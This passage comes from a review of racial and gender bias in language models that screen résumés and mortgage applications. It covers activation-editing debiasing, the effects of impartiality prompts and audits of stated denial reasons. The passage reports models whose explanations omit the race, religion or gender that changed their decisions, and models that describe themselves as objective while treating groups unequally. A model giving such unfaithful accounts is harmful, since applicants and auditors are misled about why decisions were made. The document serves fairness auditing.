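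The good results depend on redactions that the researchers wrote, so they don't show how well the method would work if the models had to write their own redactions and decide when to query. An employer that can redact reliably could just use the blinded decisions, so the extra step makes most sense when a model needs the full file for another part of the job, such as writing to the applicant.

### Moving race to the midpoint

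Karvonen and Marks left the signal in the application and edited the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on texts about White applicants and texts about Black applicants, and average the activations at each layer. This gives two averages, **r**₁ and **r**₂. The texts came from the synthetic decision questions of Tamkin and colleagues, not from résumés.
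2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary a lot anyway don't dominate. Then scale the result to length one. This is the race direction, **u**.
3. Find the position of each average along that direction and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(**r**₁·**u** + **r**₂·**u**).
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation **v** along **u** until it reaches the midpoint:

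**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

The product **v**·**u** is a number that gives the activation's position along the race direction. The researchers found a gender direction the same way and subtracted both corrections at every layer and for every word or part of a word.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8), and the White and Black averages lie at 5 and 1 along **u**, so the midpoint is 3. The White version of a file produces the activation (4.6, 2.8) and the Black version produces (2.2, −0.4), which also lie at 5 and 1. To move both to 3, the edit subtracts 2**u** from the first and adds 2**u** to the second, and both become (3.4, 1.2). Later layers then receive the same numbers for both versions.

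The researchers used the midpoint because setting the position to zero for everyone, although simpler, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting it to zero did work on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials.

The table shows racial gaps before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the gap is in favour of Black applicants. The last column shows the change in the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

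| Model | Names, Meta prompt | College, Meta prompt | Names, General Motors prompt with selection limit | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.1 |

The remaining gaps are typically under 1 point, and none of the averages for race or gender reaches 2.5. No instruction brought the gaps nearly this low across the same prompts. The researchers built the edit from names in a separate set of questions, but it also shrank the gap in the college column. This is their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

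The 2.5-point ceiling applies only to averages over the four instructions, and some individual results exceed it. Under the "hidden assumptions" text, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, compared with 3.6 before the edit. In the college test, the same edited model favoured the White versions by 4.5 points under the "both directions" wording. With 222 pairs, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. But gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the averages, and the researchers don't report how many résumés still got different decisions in their two versions.

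The edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. In the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White versions and 59% of Black ones before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Mistral's rates went from 34% and 46% to 33% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That could explain Mistral's result, but correcting a bias shouldn't push Gemma's acceptance rate well above where either group's was before. Comparing the edited decisions with blinded ones would show whether the edit restored the decisions the models would have made without the signal, or only made the groups' acceptance rates equal at some other level.

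With the bare prompt, where there was little gap to correct, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

### Control vectors for interest rates

Cook and Kazinnik used a related method on mortgage applications. They took the race pattern they had extracted from pairs of sentences and added a fixed multiple of it to the activations, which they call applying a control vector. They did this for only one group's applications. They tried multiples from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept the one that brought the two groups' interest rates closest together.

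The table shows the results when the prompt stated the applicant's race and gave a full financial profile. The differences in rates ignore direction.

| Model | Average difference (basis points) | Applications with different rates, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 6.1 | 24 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 → 9.5 | 31 → 10 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 → 3.9 | 52 → 19 |
| Command-R | 23.5 → 12.8 | 64 → 53 |
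| Command-R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 | 75 → 55 |

Across all the prompts, the average reduction was about 33%, and the largest was just over 70%. With a full profile, the reduction averaged about 45% when race was stated but only 22% when a university signaled it. The university signal is closer to the information a lender's model would receive.

With the control vector, the number of applications with different rates never fell to zero. When Mistral saw only a credit score and a university, the number rose from 58 to 72 as the vector replaced some large differences with a greater number of small ones, although the average difference fell from 29 basis points to 16.

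Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the multiple on the same 197 applications they used to measure the result. Zero was among the values they tried, so the average difference could not have come out larger than before. They didn't check the chosen values on new applications. They also report no test of general ability like the one in the hiring study, though they write that the method doesn't impair the model's overall performance.

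A lender using this version would also need to know each applicant's race to decide which applications to edit, and would then be processing applications differently because of race. The midpoint method avoids this problem by applying the same rule to everyone.

### Other routes for the signal

Both methods assume that a model represents race along one main direction at each layer. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two very small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as they judged invented applicants for university places and jobs. The applicants' names suggested that they were White, Black, Asian or Latino. Nguyen and Tan looked for a broader part of the activations that they could swap between two applicants with the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For the best matches,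 the result agreed with that of changing the name 74% to 85% of the time.

In Gemma, the method worked best when this part covered 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in each activation. Replacing its contents with the average across all four races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, much less than the midpoint edit achieved in larger models. Editing the part found using university admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But the edit could stop working when the researchers changed the prompt's layout or stated race outright, so editing can be fragile, much as instructions can. Karvonen and Marks's edit, by contrast, carried over from synthetic questions to real résumés. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from the method or the size of the models.

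There is also a mathematical reason to expect some information about race to remain. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that linear methods protect only against programs that detect an attribute along straight directions. Suppose one group's activations cluster at both ends of a line and the other group's cluster in the middle, with the same average. A linear method has no difference to remove, but a more flexible program can easily tell the groups apart, and so could the later layers of a language model. The midpoint edit may not even equalise the averages, because dividing by the standard deviations in the second step can turn the race direction away from the line between them, and any difference outside that direction survives.

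Simai and colleagues propose a more thorough method, which trains a separate network to rebuild each activation from a version with the attribute removed. On short biographies, it reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while another classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. These tests used stored activations, so they don't show how a chat model would decide on a job application. They also warn that no method can erase all of an attribute and keep all the relevant information when the two are entangled. Editing activations can therefore remove relevant information, as deleting the robotics club from a résumé does, but nobody can read the activations to see what was lost.

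Karvonen and Marks also tested the hiring edit only for bias between Black and White applicants and between men and women. Age, disability, pregnancy and other ethnic groups would each need their own directions and tests. Customers of commercial models usually lack the access needed for any such edit.

### Why telling a model to ignore race is harder than it sounds

An instruction gives the model more text to react to, and it may react in ways that have little to do with race. Nguyen and Tan tried six wordings adapted from those of Tamkin and colleagues. They measured bias on a scale from 0, when applicants of all four races get the same decisions, to 50. In the hiring task, telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 8.6 to 20.3 and lowered its acceptance rate by 20 points. Telling it that demographics must not influence the decision made it reject everyone, which brought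 the score to zero. Llama instead accepted nearly everybody. These models are far smaller than those a company would likely use for hiring, but the results show how an instruction can produce equal treatment without making the model better at judging applicants fairly.

In larger models, the instruction may leave the influence of race intact. Every hiring prompt that Karvonen and Marks used contained one of their four instructions, and changing the activations along the race direction still closed most of the gap. The models were therefore still using something close to that internal representation of race. Cook and Kazinnik's argument lacked this test. However, because Karvonen and Marks used no hiring prompts without the instructions, their test can't show that the instructions had no effect.

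The experiments with blinded copies suggest why the influence persists. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 moved further from its blinded answers when it had to judge a redacted version in the same conversation as the original, but closer to them when it was given the answer of a copy that had never seen the original. The second task is easier, since the model only has to repeat an answer. A model told to ignore race has to work out what it would have decided without knowing it, and these two models were poor at that. Removing the information has the practical advantage of making this step unnecessary.

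## Whether the disparity moves into the reasons given

Most of the audits described so far recorded a decision, a score or an interest rate. But a lender that rejects an applicant also has to give a reason, and a recruiter may want a note on why a candidate did or didn't advance. If an instruction made a model's decisions more equal but its reasons less equal, an audit of decisions alone would miss the change in reasons.

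Agarwal and colleagues tested this in mortgage lending. Their models approved or denied each loan and chose from a list of standard denial reasons, so the researchers could compare the reasons given with and without an instruction.

### Denied applications in two neighbourhoods

All 8,373 applications are real requests for home-purchase loans that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied. Each property is in an area that is at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. In the second version of each application, the property is in a similar area that is at least 70% White.

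The prompt gives the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). Versions of the prompt differ only in two further lines, which give the area's relative income and the minority share of its population.

The researchers tested four small downloadable models: Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it adapted for finance called Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 15 comparisons per model, one for each combination of five states and three minority groups. With no instruction, Llama-3.1 denied the minority-area versions significantly more often in all 15, the finance model in 13, Qwen in 11 and Mistral in 2. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1 denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-area versions and 34.0% of the White-area ones, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding.

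The gaps may be smaller among mortgage applicants in general. Lenders had already denied everyone in the sample, so these applicants were probably closer to the models' cutoffs than most. Decisions therefore had more room to change than in the audit by Bowen and colleagues, where GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all the White versions.

### Three instructions with mixed results

The fair-lending wording asks for unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics. The explicit wording tells the model to use only the application's financial details and not to use the neighbourhood's demographics or other characteristics in either the decision or the reasons. The examiner role tells the model that it is a fair-lending compliance examiner and that any influence from neighbourhood demographics would be illegal.

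The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-area versions, averaged over the 15 comparisons.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Fair-lending wording | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Explicit wording | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Examiner role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

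The explicit wording cut Llama-3.1's gap by more than half but made little difference to the gap in the finance model, which is built on the same Llama. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models. Qwen's gap grew most under the fair-lending wording, which is probably the closest of the three to what a lender would write.

The explicit wording is the easiest to judge because it forbids using both lines that differ. Any remaining gap under this wording means that the model did not fully follow the instruction, whereas under the other prompts a lender might defend giving some weight to area income.

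Some of the smaller changes could easily be noise. The averages give all 15 comparisons equal weight, although California's Black areas supplied only 44 pairs and its Hispanic areas supplied 1,690. One changed decision among those 44 pairs moves a model's average by 0.15 points, so two could account for Qwen's fall from 4.1 to 3.8. Qwen's rise to 6.8 would require 18 such changes, and Llama-3.1's fall to 5.6 would require at least 42. Agarwal and colleagues report no significance test for the changes themselves.

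Weighting every application equally also shrinks the gaps. With no instruction, Llama-3.1's gap would be about 10.4 points instead of 12.0, and Qwen's about 3.5 instead of 4.1.

The researchers report denial rates for the plain prompt but only the gaps in those rates for the instructions. Llama-3.1's smaller gap under the explicit wording could therefore come from fewer denials in minority areas, more denials in White areas, or both.

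### From collateral to credit history

When a model denied a loan, it had to choose from the nine reasons lenders use in HMDA data: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and "Other". The prompt told it to pick only reasons that were a meaningful factor. The researchers compared reasons only where a model had denied both versions of an application, so differences in the reasons can't come from one group being denied more often.

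With no instruction, the minority-area version got significantly more reasons in 47 of the 60 comparisons across the four models, and significantly fewer in one. In the comparison for New York's Hispanic areas, Mistral denied 78 of 373 applications (20.9%) in both the minority-area and White-area versions. The reported percentages suggest that these were the same 78 applications, so that changing the neighbourhood changed no decisions. Yet the denied minority-area versions got 3.47 reasons on average, and the White-area versions 2.56. Mistral gave "Other" as a reason for 40 of the denied minority-area versions (51.3%) and 6 of the White-area ones (7.7%).

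Llama-3.1's main disparity was in collateral, which it cited significantly more often for the minority-area version in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio, the prompt's only direct measure of collateral. It is hard to see why the minority share of an area's population should count against a property, although an underwriter might argue that location affects how well the property will hold its value.

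Under the explicit wording, the collateral disparity disappeared, but Llama-3.1 showed a disparity in credit history that had not been significant without an instruction. It cited credit history more often for the minority-area version in 10 of 15 comparisons, although the prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history. In the comparison for Illinois's Asian areas, for example, it cited it for 56.8% of the minority-area versions and 44.3% of the White-area ones.

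The instruction that did most to equalise a model's decisions also produced a new disparity in its reasons. Part of the change could arise because the prompt probably altered which files Llama-3.1 denied in both versions. But that wouldn't explain why it cited credit history more often for one version of a file than for the other.

One possible explanation is that the models had learned lenders' habits. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's reasons with those the real lender had recorded. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lender cited debt and collateral and the model cited debt, credit history and "Other", the lists share one reason out of four, for a score of 0.25.

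The averages were low, between 0.21 and 0.40. For three of the models, they were slightly lower on the minority-area version, which is the application as the lender saw it. Most of the extra reasons were therefore not among the lender's reasons. The low scores are less informative, because real lenders could see credit scores and savings that the models could not.

The models resembled lenders in their use of "Other" as a reason. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that lenders gave "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants. But the analysis also found that lenders cited insufficient collateral less often for applicants of colour, whereas the models cited it more often for minority areas.

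### More denials for "Other"

The table shows in how many of the 15 comparisons each model gave "Other" significantly more often to the minority-area version.

| Model | No instruction | Fair-lending wording | Explicit wording | Examiner role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
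| Total out of 60 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |

Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the rise from 20 to 35 under the fair-lending wording. Qwen changed most. In Illinois's Black areas, without that wording, it gave "Other" as a reason for 61.1% of the minority-area versions and 46.2% of the White-area ones. With the wording, it did so for 68.1% and 41.7%. Qwen also gave fewer reasons for the minority-area versions, 4.39 compared with 5.21, because it cited nearly every specific reason less often for them. An auditor who only counted reasons might have concluded that Qwen now favoured these applicants.

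The explicit wording instead lowered the total from 20 to 15. Across all nine reasons and four models, it reduced the number of significant disparities against the minority-area versions from 98 to 42. The researchers' general conclusion that instructions increase the disparity in "Other" therefore holds for the fair-lending wording and the examiner role but not for the explicit wording.

These totals count the comparisons that reached statistical significance. Whether a comparison does so depends on the number of applications the model denied as well as the size of the disparity. If a model denied fewer loans under the explicit wording, fewer comparisons would reach significance even if the disparities were the same size.

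### What lenders have to tell applicants

"Other" is hard to contest as a reason for denial because it contains no claim that anyone can check. An applicant denied for a high debt-to-income ratio can pay off debt before reapplying, or point out that the lender counted a car loan twice. An auditor can look up the ratio and see whether the lender approved other people with higher ones. If the lender cites "credit history" and the file contains none, the applicant or auditor can show that the reason is false.

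Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered".

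Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "Other" comes close to what the rule forbids. A lender could still use the model's decision and write a more specific reason in its letter to the applicant. But that reason would have to be accurate, and the lender may have no way of knowing why the model denied the loan.

Some of the other codes would also cause problems. "Credit history" can't accurately describe what a model considered if the prompt contained none. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and Qwen averaged between 4.5 and 6 with no instruction. The commentary also bars lenders from giving "incomplete application" as the reason when they had enough information to decide. In Illinois's Black areas, Qwen gave that reason for 78.1% of the minority-area versions and 66.7% of the White-area ones. The prompts lacked information an underwriter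 would want, so "incomplete" may have been a fair description, but both versions lacked the same information.

The commentary has separate provisions for scoring systems, whose factors a lender can list, and for human judgement, where the reasons must come from what the person reviewed. A language model doesn't clearly fit either category. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) addressed denial notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation's requirement to give specific reasons did not depend on the circular.

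A separate change affects proxies such as neighbourhood. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the change. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. If they do, an applicant harmed by a proxy would probably need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race, and a reason such as "Other" would provide little such evidence.

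### Limits of the mortgage audit

The missing credit scores may have enlarged the disparities. Real underwriters also see savings, employment history and detailed debts. With only a few financial figures, a model may give the neighbourhood more weight than it would in a full file. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and note that all four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

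The most serious problem with the test of the instructions is the chat format. Companies train each chat model with particular markers around the system message, which holds general instructions, and around the user's message. Agarwal and colleagues used the same markers for every model, and these were not the ones used to train Llama-3.1, Mistral or Qwen. The impartiality instructions were in the system message, so they may have had less effect than they would in normal use.

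This could explain why an instruction had little effect, as with the explicit wording on the finance model. It is a weaker explanation for cases where an instruction changed a great deal. Qwen rearranged its reasons in all 15 comparisons under the fair-lending wording, so it clearly responded to that wording, but it might have responded differently in its own format. Rerunning the audit with each model's proper format would settle this, and the researchers list it as their next step.

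### Sixty-three résumés with different outcomes

A model can explain little about a decision by choosing from nine codes, whereas a written explanation could in principle reveal that race had affected it. Agarwal and colleagues also left out the reasons given when a model denied only one version of an application, although those are the cases where the neighbourhood changed the outcome.

Karvonen and Marks looked at such cases in hiring. They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with the Meta prompt and a selection limit. Under their usual limit of 10 interviews for more than 200 applicants, the model rejected almost everyone. When they raised the limit to 20, it accepted 39% and interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones.

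On 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. The model's reasoning did not cite either as a factor in any of them. This is strong evidence that such citations are rare, though if the cases are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

They published the model's reasoning for one of these résumés, from an information technology specialist with a military background. The applicant got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but not under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations mention about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and supervisory work, and both include the same concerns about a government background and the résumé's presentation. The model concluded that Williams's skills were transferable, but that Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would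 seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

The researchers don't report repeat runs with the same name, so some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance. In those cases, race and gender had no influence for the model to disclose. But random changes would not favour one group by 10 points.

A model told that race must not influence its decision might be less likely to mention race, even if race still affected the decision. This experiment can't show whether that happened, because every prompt contained an impartiality instruction.

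### Influences that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks already knew which influences to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest details that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or writing style. For each suggestion, they then produced two versions of many applications, one with more of the detail and one with less. They checked whether decisions differed significantly between the two versions and whether the detail appeared as a reason in the explanations.

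An influence counted as unstated if the explanations cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The search covered seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. These are some of the unstated influences it found.

| Decision | Model | Difference between versions | Effect on acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Black-sounding instead of White-sounding name | +3.7 |
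| Hiring | QwQ-32B | More Spanish ability | +4.0 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Better English | +4.8 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | More formal writing | +4.4 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority religion | +3.7 |
| Admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female instead of male applicant | +4.3 |

When changing the applicant's religion changed the decision, Claude's explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair, Claude called the same debt-to-income ratio too serious to overlook in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. The language results also suggest a problem with auditing only for race and gender, because such an audit would not have tested whether better English helped applicants, which could disadvantage immigrants.

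Training a model to reason at length may not make its explanations more likely to mention these influences. On loans, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated influences in QwQ-32B, which had such training, as in the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, mentioning one race-related detail in 67.5% of its explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it counted an applicant's background as a contribution to diversity, but in lending it called such details irrelevant. The search counts even that kind of dismissal as a mention, so it can remove an influence from the list of unstated ones when the model has denied that influence. A model's statement that race played no part is not evidence that it didn't. GPT-4 Turbo also described itself as objective while charging Black applicants higher interest rates.

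To check that the search worked, the researchers told a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to either hide the preference or state it. The search found 34 of 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It is less reliable at isolating a single influence, because a language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed other details. An automatic check removed 42% of the suggestions, mostly to avoid this problem, but some flawed ones probably remain.

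Keita and colleagues tested whether gender affected the wording of recommendations. They took 300 résumés and varied the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive phrases such as "empathetic" and "decisive". With the phrases held constant, a male name line raised the salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. But it had almost no detectable effect on how often the recommendations used adjectives about warmth or assertiveness. Only one of 16 estimated effects on wording was significant, and there the male name line led to fewer assertive adjectives. The models wrote the recommendations and estimated the salaries in separate requests, so the recommendations aren't explanations of the salaries. Still, an employer that checked the recommendations for stereotyped language would have missed the effect on pay.

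Requiring an explanation also does not reliably make the decision fairer. In the head-to-head choices in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, requiring one raised the average difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups from 6.5 points to 7.2, but the change was not significant in either direction across models.

None of these studies of written explanations compared prompts with and without an impartiality instruction. They show that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its decision, but not that an instruction makes this more likely. The evidence that instructions can shift a disparity into the reasons given comes from the denial codes.

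### How an auditor can test an explanation

An auditor can't tell from one explanation whether race affected the decision. Comparing the explanations for two versions of the same application is more useful, as the reasoning about Williams and Baker shows. The auditor can count how often each reason appears for each group and check whether the application contains the facts the model relied on.

The auditor can also test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact in the application. Suppose a model denies a loan in a mostly Black neighbourhood and gives a debt-to-income ratio of 46% as the reason. The auditor lowers the ratio to 36% and reruns the application several times. If the model still denies the loan, the ratio was not enough to explain the denial. The auditor then restores the original ratio and changes only the neighbourhood.

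An application close to the cutoff might pass both tests, because changing either the ratio or the neighbourhood would be enough for the model to approve it. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete, since a ratio of 46% would have been acceptable in a mostly White area. The commentary on Regulation B does not allow a lender using a scoring system to leave out a principal reason, even if that reason's connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

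## Which applicants the models favour before any instruction

An impartiality instruction can only remove a disparity that already exists. Gao and colleagues found no detectable racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini, so an employer who added an instruction to that model's prompt and then measured no gap would not have learned whether the instruction works.

Whether an instruction narrows the gap also depends on which group the model favoured originally. Suppose an instruction raises the acceptance rate of Black applicants by 3 percentage points. That closes the gap if the model had favoured White applicants by 3 points, but doubles it if the model had favoured Black applicants by 3 points. An audit would report the same change as a success in the first case and a failure in the second.

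The direction of a model's initial bias may partly explain why instructions have looked better in lending than in hiring. GPT-4 Turbo disadvantaged Black mortgage applicants before Bowen and colleagues told it to use no bias. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks found gaps that favoured Black applicants with instructions in place. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because instructions also reduced Claude 2.0's preference for minority applicants in the audit by Tamkin and colleagues.

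### A reversal after GPT-3.5

Gao and colleagues provide the best comparison of hiring models, because they tested all fourteen on the same profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin and four had no detectable gap. Two of those nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. When the researchers compared men and women on thirteen of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten others favoured women, and two had no detectable gap.

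The table shows seven of the models. Positive gaps favour Black or female applicants.

| Model | Released | Accepted | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
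| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The difference in acceptance rates understates GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap because the model accepted so many applicants. In log odds, the gap is about 0.26, compared with 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the largest racial gap of the later models.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between older and newer models, but they tested only one older model. Other early models, such as Claude 2.0, already leaned the same way as the newer ones. Gaebler and colleagues found that eight models released by March 2024 gave women moderately higher ratings than men. Most of the eight also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, though the racial differences were smaller in the two models from Mistral.

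Gao and colleagues also suggest that models are becoming more neutral as training methods improve. The three OpenAI models in the table fit that account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, favoured Black names more than most of the older models did. GPT-5.4-mini had a smaller gap than GPT-4o-mini but nearly twice as many flips (1,775 compared with 908).

### The same model in different tasks

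GPT-3.5 did not favour White men in every audit. An and colleagues had it write e-mails accepting or rejecting job applicants. It accepted women about 2.3 percentage points more often than men, averaged over White, Black and Hispanic names, and treated Black and White names about equally. When Gaebler and colleagues had it rate real applications for teaching jobs, it gave higher scores to women and minority applicants. The three teams may have used different versions of the model, and their tasks differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the model favoured different groups.

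Small changes to a prompt can change which applicants a model favours. In the e-mail audit, Mistral-7B accepted White women and White men at nearly the same rate, about 77%, when the prompt left out their qualifications. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women. Overall, the highest and lowest acceptance rates among the six groups differed by between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. An and colleagues emphasise that Hispanic men had the lowest rate, which was true in three of the five models.

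Gaebler and colleagues also instructed GPT-3.5 to follow guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The higher ratings for women and minorities persisted. This is one of the few hiring tests run both with and without an instruction, but the wording was ambiguous because it covered disparate impact as well as unequal treatment of individuals. The mention of disparate impact could lead a model to keep favouring minority applicants.

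In mortgage audits, models mostly disadvantage Black applicants, as GPT-4 Turbo and the five models tested by Cook and Kazinnik did. Llama-3.1-8B is especially useful for comparison because it was tested in both hiring and lending. In hiring, it favoured Black names more than any other model did in the audit by Gao and colleagues. In lending, it denied applications from minority areas more often in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, and charged Black applicants slightly higher interest rates in Cook and Kazinnik's audit.

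These results aren't perfectly comparable because the audits used different signals, but they make it hard to describe Llama-3.1-8B as generally biased for or against Black people. A lender can't assume a model that favours Black applicants in a hiring audit will do the same with loans.

The direction of the bias can also change when a program searches for résumés instead of judging them. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports discrimination in a simulation of such a search, especially against Black men. The systems tested rank résumés by similarity to a job description, and they favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi.

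### Rating one applicant or choosing between two

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so each CV appeared once under each gender. The test covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

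The 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each favoured women significantly. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. But when the models rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, women scored a negligible 0.09 standard deviations higher.

A likely reason is that a forced choice turns a tiny preference into a decision. Suppose a model's underlying assessments of two CVs are 8.05 and 8.10, and a woman's name adds 0.1. Rounded to whole numbers, both CVs are rated 8 whichever one has the woman's name, so the ratings show no bias. But when the model has to choose one, it picks the CV with the woman's name in both cases.

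The order of the CVs affected the choice more than gender did. The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, which suggests that the content of the CVs often gave little basis for choosing. Rozado had generated the CVs with similar prompts, so they were close in quality. Gender would probably matter less if one candidate were clearly stronger.

Wang and colleagues used pairs of candidates whose qualifications differed, and estimated the effect of gender separately from the effects of education, experience and skills. Across 20 chat models, being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education. They estimate that the models would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time. Rozado also found an advantage for women, but a larger one.

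Most tests of impartiality instructions have had models judge one application at a time. The gap could be larger when an employer asks a model to choose among finalists, so the employer would need to test the instruction on choices as well as ratings.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Opposite gaps can also cancel out in an average. In November 2026, the journal PNAS published *Automating Inequality?*, a study of models that write résumés and models that screen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time. The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated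 occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, reports that female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where fewer than one worker in ten is a woman. The difference in scores was small, about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should check each occupation separately, because a system that looks fair on average may not be fair in any particular occupation.

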